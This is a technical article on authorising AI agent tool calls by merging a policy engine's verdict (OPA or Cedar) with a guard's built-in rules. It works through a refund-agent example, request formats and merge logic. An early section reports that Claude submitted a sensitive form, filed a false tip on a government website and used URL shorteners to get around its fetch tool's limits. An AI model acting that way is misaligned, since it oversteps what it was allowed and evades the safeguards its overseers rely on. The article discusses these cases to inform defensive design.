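# Combining an external policy service such as OPA or Cedar with built-in rules when authorising AI agents

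## How an AI agent's tool call is authorised

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, such as a function that reads a support ticket and another that pays a refund, with a name, a description and the arguments for each. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a piece of structured text such as `refund(ticket: 4812, amount: 250)`. The surrounding program parses the call, runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

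A model's tool call has no effect until the program runs the function. Before running it, the program can check whether the call is permitted with these arguments and on behalf of this user. The guard is the code that intercepts the call and enforces the decision. The check returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or require approval, which holds the call until a person agrees to it.

Many guards have built-in rules and can also query a separate policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA) or Cedar. A guard that does both gets two verdicts on the same call, so it needs a merge rule, a function that combines them into one.

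### Why the decision sits outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, such as "never refund more than $100 without asking". Microsoft called such instructions useful but unenforceable when it announced its Agent Control Specification, an open specification for checks on running agents. The model receives the instruction in the same stream of text as user messages, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls, some of which an attacker may have written. All of this text affects the model's output, and no mechanism guarantees that the model will follow the developer's instruction.

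It can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In one case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the site belonged to a government body and the model should have stopped before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. A guard that held every submission for approval would have stopped the form whatever the model did, provided it could distinguish submissions from other clicks.

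That proviso matters, because the same report includes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Those limits were in the tool, outside the model, but they failed, presumably because the shortened addresses no longer looked like the kind the limits applied to. Moving a decision out of the model makes it enforceable, but the rule being enforced can still be a poor one.

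A check outside the model can use a classifier instead of written rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But a classifier makes a statistical judgement, and it can be hard to explain afterwards why it flagged one call and passed another. OPA and Cedar apply explicit rules, so the same request against the same policies and data gets the same answer, and an auditor can read the rule that produced it.

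### Enforcing a decision and making one

In access control, a policy enforcement point allows or blocks an action, while a policy decision point evaluates rules and returns an answer but does not enforce it. When an agent calls a tool, the guard is the enforcement point. The backend, the external engine or service that the guard queries, is a decision point. The guard also stores and evaluates local rules, which makes it a decision point as well, so a single call can have two decisions.

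A deny from the backend therefore doesn't stop a tool call on its own. If the guard misreads the answer, or if someone adds a tool and forgets to route it through the guard, the function runs. Microsoft similarly criticises general-purpose engines because, although they give deterministic answers to questions about structured input, they have no model of an agent's loop. The guard must determine when to consult the engine, collect the information it needs and enforce its decision. Microsoft's specification names eight points in an agent's run, from start-up to shutdown, at which a policy can apply. The one that matters for authorising a tool call comes just before the tool runs.

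Guards also differ in where they run. ai-tool-guard's *External Backends* documents a TypeScript library that runs outside the model but in the same process as the rest of the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a guard that runs in a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools, and evaluates each request against Cedar policies. AWS argues that moving the controls out of the agent's code lowers the risk that someone bypasses them by manipulating the agent. This argument is convincing for an agent that can run commands or edit files on its host machine, since it might alter its own guard. The separation matters much less for an agent that can only read tickets and pay refunds, as long as both tools go through the library.

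### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source, general-purpose policy engine. A program sends it structured data, typically JSON, and OPA evaluates that input against its policies and any other data loaded into it, then returns a decision. Policies are written in Rego, a declarative language. A Rego rule gives a value and the conditions under which it holds. Every condition within a rule must be true, while several rules with the same name act as alternatives. If none of them applies, the result is the default if the policy sets one, and otherwise undefined, which is different from false. OPA's uses go beyond permissions, and its documentation also mentions network ranges and the registries from which container images may come. A decision can be any structured data, so a policy can return "require approval" as well as yes or no. Programs query OPA over HTTP or,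 if they are written in Go, can embed it as a library.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, lists Open Policy Agent (OPA) as "graduated", its highest level of maturity. In August 2025 the project announced that OPA's creators had moved to Apple, along with many colleagues from Styra, the company behind OPA. *Note from Teemu, Tim, and Torin to the Open Policy Agent community* said that the governance and licence would not change, and that the same maintainers would stay on, some with a new employer.

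Cedar is narrower, a language and engine for authorisation only. A request consists of the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource acted on, and the context, a record of further facts such as an amount. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that match it. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine returns Deny if any forbid policy applies. Otherwise, it returns Allow if any permit policy applies, and Deny if none does. It also returns diagnostics, which list the policies that determined the answer and any that failed with an error. When a request is denied because no policy applies, the list of determining policies is empty. Cedar has no third answer, so a guard that uses it needs a separate convention for "require approval".

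AWS created Cedar, and CNCF accepted it on 8 October 2025 at the Sandbox level, which is for early-stage projects, according to CNCF's *Cedar*. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare, MongoDB, StrongDM and Cloudinary among the adopters and maintainers. An application can include the Cedar engine as a library or use a service built around it, as AgentCore's users do. "External" therefore means external to the guard's own rules, and the backend may run in the same process or across a network.

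### Why keep two sources of rules

Some organisations use only a central policy backend or only built-in rules. The main argument for a central backend is consistency. ai-tool-guard's documentation recommends one where the organisation already maintains policies in Rego or Cedar, where several services must follow the same policy, where decisions depend on data in an external store such as a permissions database, or where auditors require a single authoritative engine. For example, if a company's billing system already limits refunds by staff role and each team that builds an agent copies the limit into its own code, the copies will stop matching the first time the limit changes. AWS also says that teams can set a boundary once for all their agents, and that AgentCore logs every decision for security and compliance staff to inspect. These reasons come from vendors and maintainers, who give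 no measurements to support them. They are still plausible, though they would apply to any large company's software, with or without agents.

Policies can be managed centrally without being evaluated on a central machine. Styra's *What is Open Policy Agent?* describes deployments with hundreds or thousands of OPA instances, each of which can run beside the application it serves. The instances pull their policies and data from one control plane and send their decision logs back to it.

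Speed is one common reason for using local rules. A rule inside the guard needs only a function call, whereas a remote backend adds a network round trip to every tool call. The difference is smaller when OPA runs on the same machine. In ai-tool-guard, local rules save no time even with a remote backend, because the library waits for the backend's response before evaluating them. Local rules save time only when the guard can decide a call without contacting the backend.

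A better reason to build in some rules is that developers know their own tools. The developer who wrote the refund function knows that its `amount` argument is in dollars and that a refund is hard to reverse, but the people who maintain company-wide policy may not know the tool exists. Developers can keep rules about such details with the tool's code and update both in the same release.

Local rules can also set a limit that applies regardless of what the central policy allows. An example rule in ai-tool-guard's documentation denies every tool that the developer has marked as critical, "even if OPA permits them". Such a rule protects the agent's owner against a mistake in the central policy, such as a broad new permission written for human staff.

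Using local rules alongside a policy backend means people have to look for policy in two places. Microsoft objects to custom checks in application code because they are hard to audit, reuse and move to another framework, and the same objection applies to a guard's local rules if they multiply. If an organisation adopted a backend to keep all its policy in one place, each local rule takes it a little further from that goal.

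### A running example

Suppose that a shop runs a customer-support agent with three tools. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `refund` pays money back, and `delete_record` erases a customer's record. The company's central policy permits reading tickets and refunds of up to $500, and it denies everything else by default. In Rego, with amounts in whole dollars, it could look like this:

```
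package support

default allow := false

allow if input.tool == "read_ticket"

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.args.amount <= 500
}
```

The Cedar version needs no default, since Cedar denies whatever no policy permits:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_ticket", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

The team that built the agent has put three local rules into the guard, highest priority first:

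1. For a refund over $100, require approval.
2. Allow any other refund.
3. Deny `delete_record`.

No local rule applies to `read_ticket`. On that call the local rules are silent, which means that they give no verdict at all.

In the course of a day the agent makes five calls. The guard evaluates its own rules and asks the backend about each of them, with these results:

| Tool call | Local rules | Backend |
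|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | silent | allow |
| `refund`, $50 | allow | allow |
| `refund`, $250 | require approval | allow |
| `refund`, $900 | require approval | deny |
| `delete_record` | deny | deny |

The team's local rules and the central policy give different results for the refunds of $250 and $900. The central policy would allow the $250 refund immediately, but the stricter local rules require a person to review it first. The central policy is stricter on the $900 refund, which it denies outright, while the local rules would let a supervisor approve it.

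No rule in the central policy prohibits large refunds. The $900 refund is denied by default, which doesn't show whether the company deliberately set a $500 ceiling for any agent or just didn't consider refunds with a supervisor's approval.

The local rules deny `delete_record` because one of them names that tool, while the backend denies it because no policy permits it. If someone later added a central policy permitting support staff and their agents to use every tool, the backend would allow `delete_record`, creating a third disagreement with the local rules. Only the backend has given a verdict on `read_ticket`, so there is no disagreement about that tool, but there would be if a guard treated the lack of a local verdict as a deny.

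## Turning a tool call into a policy request and the answer into a verdict

The support agent's call `refund(ticket: 4812, amount: 250)` contains a tool name and two arguments. OPA needs a JSON document with the fields its rules test, and Cedar needs a principal, an action, a resource and a context. The guard therefore builds a request from the call, sends it, and converts the reply into allow, require approval or deny. Building the request and converting the reply can each lose information without causing an error.

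### The refund as OPA and Cedar receive it

OPA's HTTP interface has a data endpoint, which Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* specifies. The path of the request selects a rule, and the body carries the facts under the key `input`. The shop's policy is in a package called `support`, so the guard sends:

```
POST /v1/data/support/allow

{
  "input": {
    "tool": "refund",
    "args": { "ticket": 4812, "amount": 250 }
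  }
}
```

OPA replies with `{"result": true}` because 250 is within the limit of 500, and the guard treats that as allow. For the $900 refund, the result is `false`, which comes from the policy's default line. Without that line, OPA would omit `result`. If decision logging is on, the reply also contains a `decision_id`, which the guard can store to let an auditor match the guard's log entry with OPA's.

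Leaving `/allow` off the path can turn a denial into an approval. A request to `/v1/data/support` returns the whole package, so the answer for the $900 refund becomes `{"result": {"allow": false}}`. A guard in JavaScript or Python that only tests `if result` would then pay the refund, because both languages treat that object as true.

For Cedar, the guard has to sort the call into four parts:

```
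principal   Agent::"support-agent"
action      Action::"refund"
resource    Ticket::"4812"
context     { "amount": 250 }
```

Cedar returns Allow and identifies the refund policy as the one that determined the answer. The tool call doesn't determine how to fill in the parts of the request, and the resource could equally be the customer's account. The amount has to be at the top level of the context because the shop's policy tests `context.amount`. If the guard copied the arguments into the context as a block, the amount would be at `context.args.amount`, the policy would fail with an error, and Cedar would deny the refund because no permit applied.

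### Who the principal is

An agent usually acts for somebody, so the principal could be the agent, the user or both. The shop's policies put no condition on the principal, so the choice doesn't affect the $250 refund. It would matter if the company let ordinary support staff refund up to $500 and supervisors up to $5,000. If a supervisor starts the agent and the request names only the supervisor, the agent gets the higher limit and the central policy allows the $900 refund. If the request names only the agent, the backend can limit the agent to $500, but the request doesn't show whether a supervisor or a trainee started the agent. If the request names both, a policy can require that each has the authority to make the refund.

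Existing designs differ in how they turn a tool call into a policy request. The Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source library for enforcing policy on agents, makes the agent the principal. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, the toolkit turns the ID `agent-42` into `Agent::"agent-42"` and puts all the facts it has about the call into the context. A user's role is then available as `context.role` but not as `principal.role`, because Cedar takes a principal's attributes from separate entity data. The tutorial's sample rule for administrators tests `principal.role`, so sending `role: "admin"` with the request would not satisfy it.

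ai-tool-guard has a field for the user's attributes, such as ID, roles and tenant, but none for the agent's identity. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, include both. Their draft applies to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The user, whose ID comes from the access token, is the "subject", which is this format's word for the principal. The agent's identity goes into the context, so that a policy can judge the two separately. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* treats agent and user together as the subject, even though Olivier co-founded Cerbos.

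The agent identity in a policy request may not identify a single agent. The draft's examples take it from the token's `client_id`, which identifies the client application, and Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that two hundred agents behind one host share one client identity. If the shop ran its support agent and a marketing agent on the same host, a policy that let that client pay refunds would let both agents pay them.

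Sometimes there is no user. If the support agent works through tickets overnight, the only person involved is the customer who wrote the ticket, and customers can't authorise their own refunds. For autonomous agents, the draft requires the agent's identity in the context. It still requires a subject, so presumably the agent needs its own account.

The guard should take whichever identity it sends from a verified token or session, never from the tool's arguments, which the model wrote. The MCP draft requires the guard to check the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry before using anything in it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit, warns that a compromised agent running in the same process as the guard could tamper with the facts in the request. It recommends signed fields or a separate process for high-security deployments.

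### What each guard sends

ai-tool-guard passes the backend an object called `PolicyContext`, with five fields:

- `toolName`, which is "refund" for the running example.
- `args`, which holds the ticket number and the amount.
- `userAttributes`, the facts about the user.
- `conversation`, which holds facts about the session, such as a risk score and earlier failures.
- `dryRun`, which marks a simulation.

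The developer writes the function that turns this object into a request. ai-tool-guard's example for OPA forwards the tool name, the user's attributes and the arguments, and drops the other two fields. The accompanying sample Rego policy has one rule that allows administrators and another that allows tools whose `input.tool.riskLevel` is "low". The example never sends a risk level, and `PolicyContext` has no field for one, so the second rule can never apply and the policy allows only administrators. Local rules in the same library can test a tool's risk level, so if the support team marked `read_ticket` as low-risk, only its local rules could use the label.

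Microsoft's toolkit passes a dictionary with no fixed set of fields, and Rego policies receive it unchanged as `input`. The tutorial's dictionaries contain fields such as a tool name, an agent ID, a role and a token count, but not the tool's arguments. The specification does define a `ToolCallRequest` with an `arguments` field, alongside `tool_name`, `call_id`, `agent_id` and `metadata`. A developer who followed the tutorial's pattern for the refund would send no amount, so the condition `amount <= 500` would fail for every refund and OPA would deny even the $50 one.

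Microsoft's newer Agent Control Specification (ACS) fixes the format. Microsoft calls it the canonical policy input, and for the refund it looks like this, with two of the parts left empty:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "ticket": 4812, "amount": 250 }
  },
  "snapshot": {},
  "annotations": {},
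  "tool": { "name": "refund", "id": "refund", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The `intervention_point` is the stage of the agent's run when the check happens. The `policy_target` contains what is being checked, here the tool's arguments, and where ACS found them. The `snapshot` holds everything else the guard supplies, such as the user's roles, earlier tool calls and approval status. The `annotations` field holds the results of classifiers or other checks that ran before the policy. The `tool` field combines the name from the call with details from a manifest, a configuration file where the developer lists each tool's clearance and security labels. A policy can therefore use facts about the tool that aren't in the call, as ai-tool-guard's risk rule needed to do. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes ACS as a public preview whose details may change.

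A Rego author has to look in a different place for the same two facts under each guard:

| Guard | Tool name | Refund amount |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's policy expects | `input.tool` | `input.args.amount` |
| ai-tool-guard's OPA example | `input.tool.name` | `input.args.amount` |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | `input.tool_name` | wherever the developer puts it |
| ACS | `input.tool.name` | `input.policy_target.value.amount` |

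The shop's policy would deny all five calls under each of these guards as documented. In ai-tool-guard's example, `input.tool` is an object, so comparing it with "refund" returns false and the default denial applies. This weakens the main argument for a central backend, that several services can share one policy. To share it, someone must make each guard send the fields the policy expects or write a version of the policy for each guard.

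### Tool names that change on the way

Microsoft's toolkit also converts tool names from snake_case to PascalCase for Cedar, so `read_ticket` becomes `Action::"ReadTicket"` and `refund` becomes `Action::"Refund"`. The shop's policies permit `Action::"read_ticket"` and `Action::"refund"`. Cedar compares names exactly, so neither matches and it denies every request. This mistake is at least obvious, because the agent stops working at once.

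A forbid policy that fails to match is more dangerous. One sample in the tutorial forbids `Action::"DeleteFile"` and ends with a policy that permits whatever no other policy forbids. The toolkit converts the tool name `delete_file` to `DeleteFile`, so Cedar denies the call. But the tutorial's Rego samples use the name `file_delete`, which becomes `FileDelete`. No forbid policy matches that name, so the general permit applies and the deletion goes ahead.

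If the shop's policy permitted actions in general but forbade `Action::"DeleteRecord"`, it would stop protecting customers' records as soon as a developer renamed the tool `erase_record`. The local rule against `delete_record` would also stop working, so having two sources of rules wouldn't help.

The toolkit can check policies against a Cedar schema, a file that declares the valid actions, and catch any policy that names an undeclared action. This check doesn't catch the `file_delete` problem, because the tutorial's schema also declares `DeleteFile`. It would if the schema were generated from the agent's actual list of tools, which doesn't include `DeleteFile`. The simpler protection is to permit actions by name, as the shop does, and let Cedar deny the rest by default, so that a mismatch blocks a tool instead of allowing it.

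### Arguments that a rule cannot see

Sometimes the call contains the amount but the rule can't use it. agentgateway's *MCP authorization* describes a gateway between agents and MCP servers. Its MCP authorisation rules are conditions written in Common Expression Language (CEL). They can test the tool's name, the server behind it and the claims in the user's token, but not the tool's arguments, because the gateway hasn't set the variable `mcp.tool.arguments` when these rules run.

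For the shop, the rule `mcp.tool.name == "refund"` allows the $50, $250 and $900 refunds, and leaving it out blocks all three. The gateway also uses these rules to remove forbidden tools from the list it shows the agent. No arguments exist at that point, which may explain the restriction.

The gateway's route-level authorisation policies work on the incoming HTTP request and can read the arguments, so the $500 limit has to go there. The MCP rules can still hide `delete_record` from the agent, but agentgateway warns that arguments are unavailable in them. A team that put every tool permission in the MCP rules because of their name would control which tools the agent can use but not how much money it pays out.

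### Reading the answer

The shop's policy returns true or false, but the guard must return one of three verdicts. This works as long as only the local rules can require approval. But suppose the company wants the $100 approval limit to apply to all its agents and moves it into the central policy. A boolean can't express "needs approval". If the policy returns false for a request above the limit, no supervisor sees the request. If it returns true, the money goes out unreviewed.

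ai-tool-guard's result object, `PolicyBackendResult`, can carry the third verdict. Its `verdict` field takes "allow", "deny" or "require-approval". The other fields are a `reason`, a list of `matchedRules` for the audit log, and optional `attributes`. The example function for OPA uses very little of this. It converts a true `allow` to "allow" and anything else to "deny", so it can never return "require-approval", whatever the policy contains. It also fills `matchedRules` with the same text every time, the name of the package, which tells an auditor nothing about why OPA refused the $900 refund.

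In Microsoft's toolkit the limitation is in the format itself. A backend returns a `BackendDecision` with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `allowed` | true or false |
| `action` | "allow" or "deny", with "allow" as the default |
| `reason` | an explanation for people |
| `backend` | "opa" or "cedar" |
| `raw_result` | the engine's original reply |
| `evaluation_ms` | the time taken |
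| `error` | a message if evaluation failed |

The `allowed` and `action` fields carry the same information, but they can contradict each other. A custom backend that sets `allowed` to false and omits `action` returns a denial labelled "allow", so its developer should always set both. Neither field can indicate that a call needs approval. The toolkit's local rules can't either, because Microsoft's specification gives them only `allow` and `audit`, which let the call proceed, and `deny` and `block`, which stop it. The support team couldn't write its rule for refunds over $100 in that format.

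Before this common format existed, the toolkit's integrations with OPA and Cedar had different interfaces and return types. Microsoft's *ADR 0015* (2026), which records the decision to unify them, acknowledges that conversion may lose details specific to one engine. For example, when Cedar denies the $900 refund, its list of determining policies is empty, whereas a forbid policy would appear in it. Both kinds of denial become `allowed: false`, although someone deciding whether to grant an exception would want to know whether a policy forbade the refund or none permitted it. The toolkit keeps the original reply in `raw_result`, but the `PolicyDecision` that the guard receives has no such field, so the information is lost unless someone adds it to the audit entry.

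ACS replaces the boolean with an object. Its verdicts are allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. A warn lets the call proceed with a warning, a transform changes the arguments first, and an escalate sends the call for approval. The approval limit can now go into the central policy:

```
verdict := {"decision": "escalate", "reason": "refund_over_100"} if {
    input.tool.name == "refund"
    input.policy_target.value.amount > 100
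    input.policy_target.value.amount <= 500
}
```

The upper bound prevents a conflict between rules. OPA reports an error if rules with the same name produce different values for one request. Without the bound, a separate rule denying refunds over $500 would conflict with this one on the $900 refund. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has this problem. It denies emails to external recipients and removes tracking tokens from message bodies, and an external email that contains a token meets both conditions. ACS turns policy errors into denials, so the email would not be sent, but the log would show a runtime error instead of the real reason. Boolean `allow` rules avoid the problem because they all produce the same value, true.

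### The deny rule that the guard never reads

Microsoft's toolkit queries only `data.agentos.allow` in OPA unless the developer specifies another query. The tutorial's minimal policy for agents has three `allow` rules, for web searches, file reading and administrators. It also has a `deny` rule for requests of more than 8,192 tokens from anyone who isn't an administrator.

If an analyst's agent makes a web search with 10,000 tokens, `allow` and `deny` are both true. OPA returns the value of `allow`, so the search runs. The name `deny` has no special meaning in Rego. It affects the answer only if the query or another rule refers to it, and in this policy nothing does.

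The same could easily happen in the shop. If a manager worried about fraud added a rule `deny if input.args.amount > 200`, the $250 refund would still come back as true. The policy would look stricter to anyone reading it, and a unit test of `deny` would pass. One remedy is to combine the two in a third rule:

```
default permitted := false

permitted if {
    allow
    not deny
}
```

The guard then has to query `data.support.permitted`, which can be specified in the toolkit's `query` setting. ai-tool-guard's OPA example requests the whole package, so the guard would receive the value of `deny`, but the code reads only `allow` and `reason`.

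Another sample in the tutorial gets a prohibition wrong without using `deny`. It has the rule `allow { input.tool_name != "file_delete" }` under a comment about blocking file deletion unconditionally. A request is allowed if any `allow` rule matches, so this rule allows every tool except `file_delete`, and a neighbouring rule still lets administrators delete files. The equivalent in the shop, `allow if input.tool != "delete_record"`, would approve the $900 refund. Microsoft presumably meant these samples to show the syntax, but developers copy samples. Testing one forbidden call for each prohibition would have exposed both mistakes.

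### AuthZEN as a common format

Much of this trouble comes from every guard and backend having its own format. The OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind the login protocol OpenID Connect, has a working group called AuthZEN that is trying to fix this. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define one request that any enforcement point can send to any decision point. It became a final specification in January 2026, and Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, reports 81 votes for, one against and 25 abstentions. For the refund, with a staff member called Dana as the user, a request could be:

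```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund", "properties": { "amount": 250 } },
  "resource": { "type": "ticket", "id": "4812" },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-agent" }
}
```

The backend replies with `{"decision": true}`, and may add a `context` with reasons or instructions.

The standard fixes the four parts but leaves some freedom in how to fill them. Gazitt and colleagues suggest putting an action's parameters in its properties, and describe the context as the environment, such as the time of day. Cerbos puts a tool's arguments in the resource. The shop's Cedar policy reads the amount from the context. If a backend copied each part across unchanged, the amount would therefore be missing from the context, and the $250 refund would fail despite the common format.

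The working group's answer for agents is COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), which began as the MCP draft by Tulshibagwale and Olivier. In that draft, each tool's definition includes a CEL mapping from the tool's arguments and the user's token to the four parts of the request. If a mapping refers to an argument that the call lacks, the guard must refuse to run the tool.

The tool's owner writes the mapping and knows what the arguments mean, but part of the policy can end up in the mapping. In one of the draft's examples, a tool for transferring funds compares the amount with 10,000 and sends only "high" or "standard". If the refund tool did the same with a threshold of $100, it would send "high" for both the $250 and $900 refunds, and the central policy could not apply its $500 limit.

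Members of the group have disagreed about what the policy request should specify. Auto De Medeiros (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, prefers asking whether someone may read a particular object to asking whether they may call the tool `get_file`, since most MCP tools provide access to existing systems that already have permissions. Tulshibagwale (2026) replies in *Updated COAZ proposal* that the tool's name is only the default action, and that a backend can decide on the name alone or use finer detail where it needs to.

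For the refund, asking about the underlying operation seems better. If the billing system already has a permission called `issue_refund`, the mapping can use that name, and renaming the agent's tool no longer breaks the policy. This approach also works for tools that perform two operations. In the draft's example, a tool copies a file, and the mapping produces one policy request for reading the source and another for writing to the destination, both of which must be approved.

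COAZ isn't finished. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that the AuthZEN Working Group had adopted it as a working group draft. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented it as two documents, a general framework and a binding for MCP with a default mapping for each type of MCP message. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists both as drafts, and each must become an Implementer's Draft before it can be final. A team can build on the Authorization API now, but the MCP mapping is likely to change.

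The final API has kept the boolean, so it has no separate value for "require approval". The draft *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a denial that the backend marks as requestable. A guard that ignored the mark would refuse the $250 refund, which would delay the customer but lose no money. Attaching a condition to a `true` is riskier, because the API allows but doesn't require a guard to reject a `true` whose context it doesn't understand. A guard that accepted it anyway could pay the refund and skip the condition. Another AuthZEN draft, on obligations, would require the guard to carry out every attached action.

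## The logic of merging two verdicts

For the $900 refund, the local rules require approval and the backend denies the call, so the result depends on the merge rule. Merge rules are easiest to define if the verdicts have an order, from the most lenient to the strictest:

```
allow < require approval < deny
```

The strictest-wins merge rule ranks verdicts by strictness and returns the higher of the two. For the $900 refund, it returns deny.

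Only the backend gives a verdict on `read_ticket`, because the local rules are silent. Taking the maximum still works if silent ranks lowest in the order, below allow. The maximum of silent and allow is then allow, and a silent source never changes the result. If both sources are silent, the result is silent and the guard takes its default action.

There are three main alternatives:

- First match decides consults the sources in a fixed order and stops at the first that answers. Here the local rules come first.
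- Backend alone ignores the local rules.
- Most lenient wins returns the minimum of the two verdicts. For this rule silence has to sit above deny, since otherwise the minimum would be silent whenever either source was.

Written as functions of the local verdict `x` and the backend's verdict `y`, they are:

```
strictest(x, y)     = max(x, y)    where silent < allow < approval < deny
local_first(x, y)   = y if x is silent, otherwise x
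backend_alone(x, y) = y
most_lenient(x, y)  = min(x, y)    where allow < approval < deny < silent
```

The support agent's five calls then come out as follows:

| Merge rule | `read_ticket` | $50 | $250 | $900 | `delete_record` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wins | allow | allow | approval | deny | deny |
| First match decides, local first | allow | allow | approval | approval | deny |
| Backend alone | allow | allow | allow | deny | deny |
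| Most lenient wins | allow | allow | allow | approval | deny |
| Strictest wins, local silence read as deny | deny | allow | approval | deny | deny |

The four merge rules agree on three of the calls. Each rule gives a different pair of results for the $250 and $900 refunds, so a team can find out which rule its guard uses by trying those two calls. "Strictest wins" is the only rule that both sends the $250 refund to a supervisor and refuses the $900 one, so it enforces both the team's $100 limit and the company's $500 limit.

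A first-match guard that consulted the backend first would produce the same results as the backend alone. The shop's backend returns a verdict for every request, with deny as the default, so the guard would never reach the local rules.

The "most lenient wins" rule suits a different situation, where each source grants access in its own area. *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, 2000) gives the example of an organisation's main gate. Each division knows who needs to reach it, so the gate should open for anyone authorised by at least one division. The shop's two sources both exist to limit the same agent, and under "most lenient wins" the company's permission cancels the team's approval rule.

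These merge rules are older than AI agents. The standards body OASIS defines several "combining algorithms" in version 3.0 of XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language. XACML's deny-overrides corresponds to "strictest wins", permit-overrides corresponds to "most lenient wins", and first-applicable corresponds to "first match decides".

XACML has no verdict for approval. The nearest equivalent is a Permit with an obligation, an action that the enforcement point must be able to carry out to let the request through. For the $250 refund, the local policy would return Permit with an obligation to get a supervisor's agreement, and the central policy would return a plain Permit. Deny-overrides returns Permit only after checking every policy, so it keeps the obligation. Permit-overrides stops at the first Permit, and the standard lets an engine evaluate the policies in any order. The refund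 would therefore need a supervisor's agreement only if the engine happened to evaluate the local policy first. A guard avoids this problem if it treats approval as a separate verdict with its own place in the order of precedence.

### When no rule applies

If the guard treats the absence of a local rule as a deny, the strictest-wins rule refuses `read_ticket`, and the agent can't read the messages it is supposed to answer. The team had no objection to reading tickets and just wrote no rule about it. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) gives this reason for a separate "not applicable" decision: when two departments combine their policies, the requests a department wants to prohibit need to be distinguishable from those it doesn't care about.

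When a policy gives no verdict, the guard must eventually default to allow or deny, and the result can depend on whether it does so before or after the merge. *Access Control via Belnap Logic* (Bruns and Huth, 2011) discusses a city that wants one policy for its two libraries. One library lets the public into its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy gives no verdict on coatroom access. If each missing verdict becomes a deny before the merge, the two verdicts conflict, and a city that resolves conflicts by denying access closes the coatroom. If the city merges first and applies the default afterwards, the coatroom stays open, which is the sensible result.

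Bonatti and colleagues have no separate value for silence. In their algebra, a policy is the set of accesses it permits, each consisting of a subject, an object and an action, and anything outside the set is refused. Requiring both policies to agree means taking the intersection of the two sets, which leaves out `read_ticket`. Their algebra can still get the right answer with an operator called overriding, which replaces part of one policy:

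```
override(P1, P2, P3) = (P1 − P3) ∪ (P2 ∩ P3)
```

Let P1 be the central policy, P2 the local one, and P3 the refunds that the central policy permits. A refund then needs permission from both policies, while the central policy alone decides everything else, including `read_ticket`. The drawback is that someone has to specify which requests the local policy covers and keep that specification up to date. If the central policy were later changed to permit every tool, the local rule against `delete_record` would have no effect, because P3 covers only refunds. If the local policy instead returns a separate value when none of its rules apply, the guard can determine for each call whether the local rules cover it.

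Bruns and Huth use Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, with the values grant, deny, gap and conflict. A gap is what this section calls silence, and a conflict means that one source grants and another denies. The logic ranks these values by permissiveness, from deny to grant, and separately by information, with gap at the bottom, grant and deny in the middle, and conflict at the top.

Under the second order, the guard merges verdicts in two steps. It first combines the information from both sources, so that grant plus gap is grant and grant plus deny is conflict. It then resolves any conflict, either as deny, which gives "strictest wins", or as grant, which gives "most lenient wins". The "first match decides" rule has its own operator, `p > q`, which returns the answer of `p` unless that is a gap, in which case it returns the answer of `q`.

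The ordinary "and" of Belnap's logic belongs to the first order and grants only if both sources grant, so combining a grant with a gap gives a gap. That would be the result for `read_ticket`, and a guard that denies by default would refuse the call. "Both must allow" and "neither may object" are therefore different merge rules, and a developer can't tell which one to expect from documentation that describes a guard only as combining two sources with AND.

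Belnap's four values correspond to the four possible sets of answers: nothing, grant, deny, or both. They don't include approval, but a guard with three verdicts can likewise record the set it received, which is {allow, require approval} for the $250 refund and {require approval, deny} for the $900 one. The strictest-wins rule then picks the strictest verdict in the set. If the guard logs the set as well as the result, an auditor can see that the sources disagreed.

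A source can also be silent because the request lacks a fact. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi give an XACML policy that lets everyone except doctors use a log. If a doctor's request omits the role, the rule against doctors doesn't match and the policy permits access. Similarly, if the support team added a rule denying refunds to accounts flagged for fraud but the guard left the flag out of the request, the rule would never match and the local rules would treat the account as clean. Microsoft's draft specification for its Agent OS policy engine requires a condition on a missing field to evaluate to false without causing an error. XACML lets the policy's author mark an attribute as required, and its absence then counts as a failure.

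### When evaluation fails

A failed evaluation differs from finding no applicable policy, because it might have returned deny had it succeeded. XACML therefore uses Indeterminate for the first case and NotApplicable for the second.

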